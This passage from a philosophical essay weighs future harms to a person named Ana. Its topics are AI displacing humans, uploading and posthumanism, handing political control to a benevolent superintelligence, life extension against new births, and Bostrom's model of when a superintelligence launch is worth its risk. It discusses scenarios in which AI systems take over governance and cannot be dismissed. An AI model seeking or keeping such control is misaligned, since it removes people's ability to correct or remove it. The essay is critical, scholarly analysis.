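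He then supposes that the paperclip lovers become the most powerful group by entirely honest means. Everyone else keeps a garden that is huge by present standards, but most of the galaxies become paperclips. Carlsmith would consider this a catastrophic waste. But he thinks it differs greatly from killing people and taking their belongings, much as racing another country to settle empty land differs from invading it.

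This distinction helps people who want the future to contain as much joy as possible but are horrified by what the total view implies about Ana. They can try hard to fill empty galaxies with happy minds while denying that this goal entitles anyone to her body or home. They can also object to cruelty in someone else's garden, since Carlsmith would let outsiders enter to stop the owner from torturing anyone there, including a digital mind.

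But boundaries protect what someone already has. Carlsmith says distant galaxies are not ours in any meaningful sense, so his argument gives humanity no right to own one. Bostrom's reserve would have to rest on fairness or generosity. Boundaries would also protect the digital minds' property from us. Carlsmith thinks it would be prejudice to deny peaceful AIs a say in a society they already share with us just because they are not human.

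Respect for property would not be enough to keep Ana alive either. Shulman and Bostrom expect that cheap digital labour could push wages below what a human needs to live on. Ana might then sell her house and land to buy food, legally and voluntarily, until she had nothing left to sell. Carlsmith acknowledges that a world could obey such minimal rules and still end with every conscious being dead or dispossessed. To prevent that, people would need a guaranteed share as well as secure boundaries.

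### Becoming posthuman instead of making way

Ana would not have to compete with the new being if she could become it. In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom argues that there may be ways of thinking and feeling as far beyond our brains as ours are beyond a chimpanzee's, and that people should have the chance to explore them. He thinks the right way to favour human beings is to help them live up to their own ideals, and he does not ask us to prefer posthumans to humans. Ideally, he thinks, everyone should have the opportunity to become posthuman.

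Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gave a less hopeful reason in *The Merge*, a 2017 blog post. He argued that two species that both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict, so merging with machines was probably our best prospect. Otherwise, he feared, we would bring digital intelligence into being and then fade away. He thought a merge might involve electrodes in the brain, or just very close friendships with chatbots.

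A friendship with a chatbot might make Ana happier, but she and the chatbot would still be separate and could need the same electricity. An implant that made her cleverer would improve Ana herself, but she could still end up competing with machines that were entirely artificial and saw no reason to merge with a human.

### What has to survive

A better future compensates Ana for what she gives up only if she is the one who has it. In *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, Sauchelli describes two leading theories of what we are. According to animalism, each of us is a living human organism, and on one plausible account, an organism lasts as long as its internal organisation continues. According to the psychological approach, each of us is a mind. If surgeons moved Ana's brain into another body and her memories went with it, many people would say she had changed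 bodies. If machines kept her old body alive without any mental life, they would say she was no longer there.

The theories agree about ordinary medicine and disagree about more radical changes.

| Change | Would Ana survive if she is an organism? | Would Ana survive if she is a mind? |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine gives her 40 more healthy years | yes | yes |
| Artificial parts gradually replace everything except her brain | probably not | yes |
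| A computer runs a copy of her mind after her brain is gone | no | only if a mind like hers can exist in a computer, and the copy continues it |

Many people will think that Ana obviously survives the change described in the middle row. Sauchelli suspects that if all of us went through it, many people who worry about existential risks would not call that our extinction. That counts in favour of the psychological approach. But its defenders disagree about which parts of the mind have to last, how much of them has to last, and whether the same brain has to sustain them.

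Whether a person survives enhancement depends partly on how much of their mind has to last. Parfit suggested that a person continues if at least half the usual number of mental connections hold from each day to the next, in an unbroken chain. Suppose Ana improves herself gradually and keeps 90 percent of her memories, aims and character each year. After 50 years she will have about half a percent of what she started with, but the chain will be unbroken. If engineers made the same change overnight, the chain would break, and on this theory Ana would not survive.

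She might reasonably care about more than the chain. If almost nothing she now values is left in 50 years, she has a weaker stake in what happens then, for the reason McMahan gave about minds with only slight ties to their future. A slow, limited enhancement could therefore be better for her than one that turned her into something superb in which she could recognise nothing of herself.

Uploading also might not preserve the person. A computer could start running a copy of Ana's mind while she was still in the laboratory. The copy might remember her childhood and believe it was Ana, but if technicians then killed the woman in the laboratory, the copy's survival would be no comfort to her. It is hard to see why she would fare any better if the scan had destroyed her brain a moment before the copy woke. Parfit thought this showed that being the same person matters less than we suppose, and that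 having a copy can be about as good as ordinary survival, but few people would want to rely on that view without being sure of it.

If Ana has 40 good years left and an upload would have 1,000, uploading now gives her more good years on average as long as the upload has more than a 4 percent chance of being her. But if she waits until she has a week to live, she risks only that week. Nobody else could make that gamble for her, because if the upload would not be her, scanning her brain against her will would be killing her.

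### Who counts as one of us

Sauchelli mainly asks what "we" means when people warn that AI could wipe us out. Ord counts any new kinds of moral agents we create as part of humanity, and the philosopher Hilary Greaves would not be troubled if our descendants gradually evolved into another species. Sauchelli considers defining humanity as *Homo sapiens* and any organisms suitably related to us. But people who hope to survive as uploads cannot accept that definition, because they expect to go on existing without being organisms.

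If we are minds, and a computer can have the right sort of mind, then some AIs might be members of humanity, as "exceptionally gifted" relatives. If only they survived, humanity would not necessarily be extinct. On the same theory, an event that cut everybody off from their memories would be a disaster for humanity even if no organism died. Sauchelli doubts that present AI systems qualify as members, and is not convinced that a digital system could have our kind of consciousness.

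Even under the wider definition, which a successionist might welcome, Ana would lose her 40 years if everyone now alive died and conscious machines carried on. We could call the machines "us" and say that humanity had survived, but her loss would be the same. Sauchelli accepts that it could be a catastrophe if such beings violently destroyed all *Homo sapiens*, even if it did not count as the extinction of all of us.

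Torres objects to becoming posthuman because it could end the human species as surely as replacement by machines. Among the technologists, Torres criticises Altman, who signed up with the company Nectome to have his brain digitised if he dies too soon. Torres also criticises Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has written that digital human minds might someday help humanity transcend its physical limits, though he says this carries risks. Torres concedes that Amodei would probably never say in public that our species should die out.

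If every person chose the change and survived it, the species could end without anyone dying. Latin ended in a similar way. Over centuries, its speakers shifted to Spanish, French and other languages, but no generation lost the ability to talk to its children. Something valuable may still disappear, and anyone who thinks humanity is worth keeping for its own sake, as Cohen and Frick do in different ways, could regret that. Torres has less reason to regret it, having defended, with some qualifications, the view that extinction is bad only if the process of going extinct is bad.

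Torres's argument about people who decline the change is more worrying. Some people want humans to live alongside posthumans. Torres calls this the coexistence view and considers it totally implausible, because unenhanced humans would be useless to posthumans and would use up resources that posthumans wanted. Shulman and Bostrom point out that we protect many who are expensive to support, including elderly people, white rhinos and the British royal family. The rhinos are a mixed precedent, since the last male northern white rhino died in 2018 despite having armed guards. But people do not keep their grandparents alive for their usefulness, and posthumans who had once been human might feel similarly about us. Torres has shown that coexistence would depend on what posthumans cared about, which is a good reason not to create any until we know what that would be.

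Another danger is that the choice to become posthuman would not be free. If unenhanced people could no longer earn a living, the enhanced could displace Ana without using force. She might accept an upload that she expected to end her existence, hoping that the copy would look after her daughter.

### Living under a benevolent ruler

Even a future in which everyone survives and has plenty could leave people with no say in how it goes. Teslo reported in November 2026 that many people who work on AI in San Francisco expect humanity to entrust its future to a benevolent superintelligence and live on in comfort, and that they regard this as one of the better outcomes. She calls it closer to a dystopia. She asks what democracy would mean there and when most of humanity would have consented to it, and she sees no satisfying account of how people would still be useful to one another.

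In Astral Codex Ten's *Against Against Handover*, Scott Alexander argues that well-designed AIs in positions of power might serve human interests best. He rejects successionism, which he takes to mean that AIs should kill humans or override their interests. He thinks of the state as a service provider. We would let robots collect rubbish if they did it better than people, he argues, and he sees no reason to treat legislators or presidents differently. He asks readers to imagine an election in which one candidate is an AI that is wiser, kinder and more honest than its rivals and agrees with the reader on more issues.

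Alexander also argues that humans may be unable to keep power safely in their own hands. Today, a president who wants to become a tyrant needs workers and soldiers to cooperate, and enough of them would refuse. Once AIs do the work and the fighting, the tyrant would need only AIs that follow orders. Alexander thinks that to prevent this, the AI soldiers would have to be loyal to democracy itself and not to any official. We would then depend on the AIs' values even if humans still held every office.

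This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks that keeping humans in office would be enough. But relying on soldiers to refuse to take part in a coup is different from letting them make the laws, and Alexander's proposals vary widely in how much control they give to AI. In one, each citizen has an AI that learns their political opinions and negotiates for them, and they can overrule it whenever they like. Teslo says Alexander seems to prefer a much stronger version, in which people first satisfy themselves that a godlike AI has good values, then ask it to arrange the world as it sees fit.

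The comparison with a service provider fits the AI president much better than the godlike AI. A city can replace a company that does a bad job of collecting the rubbish, and voters can remove an AI president after one term. If the godlike AI turned out to have a flaw, people could not dismiss it, and their children would live under it without having agreed to. Everyone's claim to continued existence would then depend on whether the AI kept respecting it.

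Amodei rejects such a handover, according to NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*. He thinks we should never give up self-determination for efficiency or security, even if autocracy did make better or faster decisions than democracy, as its defenders have always said. He applies the same argument to government by AI. He distinguishes this from letting an AI drive a car or design a drug, which he often favours.

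It is harder to say how much Ana would lose under a benevolent AI. She would keep her 40 years, her friends and her research, and the political power she would lose is one vote among millions. People forced to choose between dying and living well under a government they could not remove would nearly always choose to live, as many in history have, so losing self-government seems less bad than losing one's life. But Nagel's brain-injured adult is contented too, and we still think something terrible has happened to him. Axios reported that Elon Musk said we would be "like pet Labradors" under a superintelligence. If people grew so used to being looked after that they could no longer run anything themselves, they would have suffered a milder form of the same harm, and they might not mind it either.

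In *Being Against Handoverism*, the blogger thezvi opposes handing over control but thinks every suggested alternative he knows of is either worse or too unstable to last, except not building superintelligent AI. That would leave people in charge of their future, but they would wait longer for the wealth that was supposed to provide for everyone, and perhaps for the medicine that could have kept Ana alive.

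## Whether to extend existing lives or make room for new ones

If the Earth can support only so many people, medicine that kept Ana alive longer would leave less room for new people. A society that turned down such medicine would make room without killing anyone, so a constraint on killing doesn't settle whether it should. This choice therefore tests more directly whether a duty to give living people more years comes before any duty to add new people.

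### Singer's anti-ageing drug

Singer's "Research into Aging" (1991) discusses a drug that slows ageing. As the philosopher Russell Blackford describes the case in a 2009 post for the technology think tank IEET, the drug works from middle age onwards and lengthens the average life from about 75 years to about 150. The extra years are well worth living, but people spend them with the health of someone in their sixties or seventies today, and life may have lost some of its freshness. Because resources are limited, a society that uses the drug must halve the number of births.

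Reason's *Radical Life Extension and the Problem of Malthusian Hells* uses a happiness scale from 0 to 10, on which people average 5 in their first 75 years and 4 in the next 75. If there is room for a billion people at a time, then over 150 years there can be either a billion 150-year lives or two billion 75-year lives.

| | Without the drug | With the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Number of lives | 2 billion | 1 billion |
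| Length of each life | 75 years | 150 years |
| Average happiness in a year | 5 | 4.5 |
| Happiness in each life | 375 points | 675 points |
| Total happiness | 750 billion points | 675 billion points |

Each person who takes the drug has a much better life, but the total is lower because the second half of a long life adds 300 points and replaces a short life that would have added 375. Singer judged by the total and concluded that "we should recommend against any further development of the anti-aging drug" (quoted in Blackford's *Double your life span*, 2007). A person-affecting view supports the opposite conclusion, because each living person who misses the drug loses 300 points, while people who are never born lose nothing.

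Singer later became friendlier to the research, arguing in *Do We Really Want to Live to Be 1000 Years* (2012) that even a small chance of success made it a better bet than some far better-funded fields. He also offered a reason to prefer fewer, longer lives: only people who are born can know what death takes from them. On the deprivation account, though, the loss matters whether or not they know about it.

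### Whether the figures are right

In *Superlongevity and utilitarianism*, Mark Walker (2007) defends long lives on utilitarian grounds, citing research that found people are on average happiest in their later years. According to Fight Aging!'s *Overthinking and the Utter Absence of a Need For Justification*, happiness over a lifetime is roughly U-shaped, with its lowest point in the late thirties or early forties. If people's happiness averaged 5 in their extra years, total happiness would be the same with or without the drug. If it averaged 6, the total with the drug would be 75 billion points higher. But nobody has ever lived to 150, so using this research to predict happiness in the extra years means extending the curve far beyond the ages at which anyone has measured it.

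Walker adds that the happiest people would be the most likely to take the drug. Suppose the people who take it average 6 in their first 75 years and then drop a point, as in Singer's case. Their extra years are then as happy as the average newcomer's, so the loss disappears.

Both replies accept that the right choice depends on the total. On that view, it would be wrong to develop the drug if the extra years averaged 4.9 and the people who took it were no happier than anyone else. It seems strange for Ana's extra 75 years to depend on that.

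Longer lives may not require fewer births either. In *The ethics, economics, and demographics of delaying aging*, Kuruc and Manley expect the same number of people to live more and better years, which would be good under nearly every moral theory. If two billion people had long lives instead of one billion, Singer's happiness levels would give a total of 1,350 billion points. Twice as many people would then be alive at once, but Reason points out that the countries with the longest lives already have too few births to replace their populations, so slower ageing there would fill places that might otherwise stay empty.

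### Denying years to people who want them

The bioethicist John Harris argues that saving a life is only postponing a death. If so, we need the same kind of reason to refuse someone a treatment for ageing as to refuse them a treatment for pneumonia, and nobody would withhold antibiotics from a patient to make room for a baby. The anti-ageing researcher Aubrey de Grey makes a similar comparison in *Old People Are People Too* (Cato Unbound, 2007). We all want cures for cancer and heart disease, so he finds it bizarre to hesitate over treating ageing, which he considers the root cause of both.

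Arrhenius (2008), in *Life Extension versus Replacement*, quotes de Grey as saying that there is no moral distinction between shortening a life and not acting to extend it, and objects that this simply postulates a right to go on living. De Grey doesn't need so strong a claim for the comparison with pneumonia. The comparison works best against a government that bans an existing drug to make room for births. A government that spends its research money on malaria instead of ageing also leaves Ana with fewer years, but it is helping other people who would otherwise die.

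Blackford accepts all of Singer's figures but still wants the drug. He thinks benevolence means wanting the people who come to exist to have good lives, and that people have better lives in the world with the drug. Reason reports his example of a kind god who can create either a billion people with an average happiness of 6 or six billion with an average of 1.5. The second world has more total happiness each year (9 billion points versus 6 billion), but he thinks a kind god would create the first.

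This is persuasive when the larger population is fairly miserable, and less so when the difference is small. If only the quality of lives mattered, one person with a happiness of 6.1 would be better than a billion people with a happiness of 6. Blackford can avoid that result because he thinks we value many things besides well-being, but some of those things might also count in favour of having more people.

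John K. Davis considers what happens if people take life-extension treatment and keep having children. The world becomes crowded, and the crowding harms people who never wanted the treatment. In his example, as Reason describes it, 17 people in every 100 want the treatment and would gain 500 years each, or 8,500 in all. The other 83 live 100 years each without it, or 8,300 in all. He concludes that a ban would do more harm than good. His case is stronger than this narrow margin suggests, because a year in a crowded world is usually far better than no year at all.

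He then asks whether a society should make people choose between treatment and children. He guesses that out of 100 people, 31 would want both, 19 would give up children for the treatment, and 50 would give up the treatment for children. Counting 500 years for each person who takes the treatment and 100 for each who doesn't, those who want both have 15,500 years at stake and the rest have 14,500. He therefore favours letting everyone do as they like. But the numbers are guesses, and the result reverses if two of the 31 would rather go without children.

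Comparing people one at a time gives a steadier answer. Someone who misses the life-extension treatment loses 500 years of life, and nobody loses that much through crowding unless it becomes bad enough to kill people. Davis thinks people would stop extending their lives before that happened, but they might not, because each person would gain all of their own extra years and bear only a tiny part of the crowding they caused.

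### The same amount of life in fewer people

Arrhenius compares two outcomes in which every year of life is equally good. In one, five billion people each live 200 years. In the other, five billion people each live 100 years and are followed by another five billion who do the same. On the total view, these outcomes are equally good because they contain the same total happiness. Many people prefer the longer lives, but it is hard to say why.

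One theory subtracts a fixed amount, called the critical level, from the value of every life, so adding lives adds subtractions. In Singer's case, the drug produces the better outcome if the critical level is above 75 points, the happiness of 15 ordinary years. Protecting Ana, who has already had 40 good years, would require a much higher level, above the value of 40 good years. This is because her survival gives one life of 80 good years, while the swap gives one of 40 and one of 80.

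A level that high has terrible results. Suppose it is 50. Adding 100 people who each have 49 good years then makes the world worse by 100 units. Adding one person whose life contains 40 units more misery than happiness makes it worse by only 90, so on this theory we should prefer to add the miserable person. Arrhenius calls this kind of result the Sadistic Conclusion and rejects the theory because of it.

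He finds it more promising to say that an outcome is worse if someone in it is worse off than they could have been. People who live 100 years could complain that they might have had 200, while nobody who is never born can complain. He eventually rejects this idea too, because of its implications in other cases. In *Extension and replacement*, Masny (2025) agrees that a fully compelling justification is hard to find, and offers a new account that also covers animals and humanity as a whole.

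MacLean (2024), in *Longevity*, sees no reason to think a society is better because the same amount of life is divided among fewer people, and concludes that rich countries should not spend health care money on lengthening the normal lifespan. He may be right about the distant future, where we would only be deciding whether different people should have long or short lives. But Ana is already alive, and whatever reason we have to care about her for her own sake applies to her next 40 years, not to how a society five centuries from now divides up its years.

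### A world with few children

The philosopher Larry Temkin doubts that a world without new generations would be better than ours, even if its inhabitants loved their long lives. If 8.3 billion people each lived 1,400 years and the population stayed the same size, births would have to fall from roughly 130 million a year now to about 6 million. Only about one person in 78 would be under 18.

Much of what people would miss in that world is good for the people who already live there, such as raising children or having young colleagues who think the old ones are wrong. Newcomers may also help a society adapt and improve morally, since few people give up the prejudices they grew up with. These are good reasons to keep some births, but much weaker reasons to let anyone die. We don't deny old people medical treatment because they are prejudiced, and there are gentler ways to limit their power,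 such as capping how long someone may hold an office.

But looking after the living doesn't resolve Temkin's worry. As with Glover's infertility drug, anyone who thinks something would be missing needs an impersonal reason, and then has to decide how many years of Ana's life that reason outweighs.

### Bostrom's gamble

We have assumed so far that the life-extending treatment is safe, but it might come from a superintelligence that could also kill everyone. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks when it would be best to launch one if we count only the interests of people who already exist. He compares the decision to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, since about 170,000 people already die every day. He does not claim that, all things considered, we should count only those interests.

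His simplest model compares launching now with never launching. Let *p* be the risk that the launch kills everyone, *L* the number of years people can expect to live if it succeeds, and *l* the number they can expect without it. Launching raises their expected lifespan if

(1 − *p*) × *L* > *l*.

He sets *l* at 40 years, which is also what Ana has left. For *L*, he supposes that medicine keeps everyone as safe from death as a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07 percent of such people die each year, which implies a life of around 1,400 years. If the risk is 20 percent, launching gives Ana an average of 1,120 more years instead of 40. She would gain on average at any risk below about 97 percent.

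The answer depends heavily on whether success would defeat ageing. If success gave her only 60 years instead of 40, a 20 percent risk would still be worth taking, because she could expect 48 years on average rather than 40, but a risk above one third would not. Doubts about whether she would get the treatment matter less. If a successful launch had only an even chance of giving her 1,400 years, and otherwise left her with 40, her average after a success would be 720 years. The highest acceptable risk would fall only to about 94 percent.

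### What moves the best date

Waiting can make the launch safer. Suppose the risk starts at 20 percent and safety research removes a tenth of it each year. If Ana waits a year, the risk falls to 18 percent and a launch is worth 1,148 years to her instead of 1,120. But someone with her average prospects has about a 2.5 percent chance of dying during that year, which lowers the figure to 1,119, plus the year she spends waiting. The two choices are therefore worth almost the same to her, and the best delay, calculated exactly, is about eight months. After that, each year of waiting removes less risk, while her chance of dying stays the same.

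The optimal delay is longest when safety improves at a moderate pace. Suppose the risk starts at 50 percent. If it falls each year by 1 percent of its current level, waiting helps so little that it is best to launch at once. If it falls by 10 percent a year, the optimal delay is 9.4 years, and if it falls by 90 percent a year, the optimal delay is less than two years. The next table uses figures from the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* to show how other assumptions change the delay when safety improves by 10 percent a year.

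| Assumptions | Risk starts at 20 percent | Risk starts at 50 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 8.1 months | 9.4 years |
| Each later year counts 3 percent less | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| The same, and life after success is twice as good | no delay | 6.7 years |
| The same, and extra years matter less in a longer life | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Discounting, which means giving less weight to years further in the future, changes the results more than the table suggests. At 3 percent a year, 1,400 expected years count for about as much as 33 undiscounted ones, and 40 count for about 18. If safety never improved, the highest acceptable risk would drop from 97 percent to 44 percent. It would rise again to 72 percent if life after success were twice as good. The acceptable risk therefore depends heavily on how much people care now about years they might live centuries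 from now.

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once developers have the finished system to study. In many of his scenarios, the best course is therefore to reach that point quickly and then pause for a few months or years before using the system widely. The length of the pause would depend on test results. He warns that a badly run pause could push the work into secret military programmes, or become permanent.

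### How concern for the living can favour haste

A person-affecting view protected Ana from being replaced by someone better off, but here it supports risking everyone's life, including hers. The total view, which allowed replacing her, now favors caution. Suppose each year of delay lowers the risk by only a tenth of a percentage point. Waiting isn't worth it for living people, since about 2.5 percent of them would die each year. But by the exchange rate in "Astronomical Waste", where lowering the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of ten million years, the same reduction would be worth a delay of a million years.

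Bostrom wrote in 2003 that people who care only about the living have more reason to hurry. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) similarly finds that a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity to accept, and that selfish people who want to survive should be willing to risk even more. Binder worries that spreading safety techniques may therefore not always make us safer, presumably because people who face a smaller risk may launch sooner.

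Caution on the total view is little comfort to Ana, however, because she would have to wait, and would probably die waiting, for the sake of people who may live long after her.

### Who may take the gamble

A surgeon needs the patient's consent, and one reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that its comparison with surgery leaves out the patient's wishes and lets a utilitarian planner decide on the operation. Bostrom answered that we can work out what is at stake in a choice without deciding who should make it, and that the real decision will probably not be fully legitimate anyway. That fairly describes what his model is for, but people who wanted to launch a superintelligence could not use the model to show that they had a right to.

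Doctors operate without consent on unconscious people who will otherwise die, but they may not operate on a conscious adult who refuses, even if the operation would give her many more years on average. Ana might accept a 20 percent risk for the chance of 1,400 years, while her neighbour might want only his 40 years and the knowledge that his children will outlive him. Nobody can launch a superintelligence for Ana without involving him. Small children like Ben have most of their lives at stake and cannot give or refuse consent.

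An average also doesn't show who dies. In a footnote, Bostrom says that *p* could stand for the share of humanity that the launch is expected to kill. Under the formula, a launch that was certain to kill 97 people in every 100 and give the other three 1,400 years each would then be worthwhile, because the average is 42 years, which is more than 40. Most people would call this mass murder for the benefit of a few. Bostrom does not recommend this, and his later models give less weight to extra years in lives that are already long. But the basic calculation makes no distinction between a risk that everyone shares and a plan to sacrifice most people for the rest, which is what Rawls and Nozick objected to.

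People who face the same risk can have different reasons to take it soon. Suppose again that waiting a year lowers the risk from 20 percent to 18 percent. An 85-year-old with a one-in-ten chance of dying that year loses about 86 expected years by waiting, while a healthy 20-year-old gains about 28 because she will almost certainly live to see the safer launch. Bostrom expects people who are old, sick, poor or miserable to do better with an earlier date, and thinks giving priority to the worst off would generally bring the date forward.

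That depends on who counts as worst off. If a person has had a full life by about 70 and gains little after that, the young have far more to lose, and he accepts that the best date would be much later. He rejects this view because old age now usually brings illness and loneliness, which the treatment would remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. These patients clearly valued the time they had, but the study doesn't show that they would have risked all of it for another thousand years, or risked their grandchildren's lives along with their own.

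The mathematician Olle Häggström is 58, so by this reckoning he has more to gain from haste than most people. But in *Full speed ahead* he finds the case for haste "abhorrent" in present circumstances, and fears that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. Readers of the online version objected more generally that earlier generations who reasoned this way would have gambled humanity on any faint hope of immortality. The formula doesn't justify gambling on just any faint hope. A potion with a one-in-a-thousand chance of giving everyone 1,400 years, and otherwise fatal, is worth only 1.4 years on average. But if the chance were 5 percent, it would be worth 70 years, and a medieval king who cared only about his living subjects' expected years should have made them all drink it.

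Bostrom replied that caring about existing people may be one part of a more complicated morality, and that governments already do far more for living citizens than for people who might exist in thousands of years. Both points seem right. But living people also care whether humanity survives after they die, and adding up their own expected years of life leaves that out.

Ordinary medicine could reduce the disagreement. If we became confident that treatments would cut age-related decline by 90 percent within five years, he thinks it might make sense to delay the launch for 50 years, because most people now alive could expect to live to see it. Singer advised against the drug because it left too little room for new people, but in this case it would give old people a reason to wait until the launch was safer for everyone who came after them.
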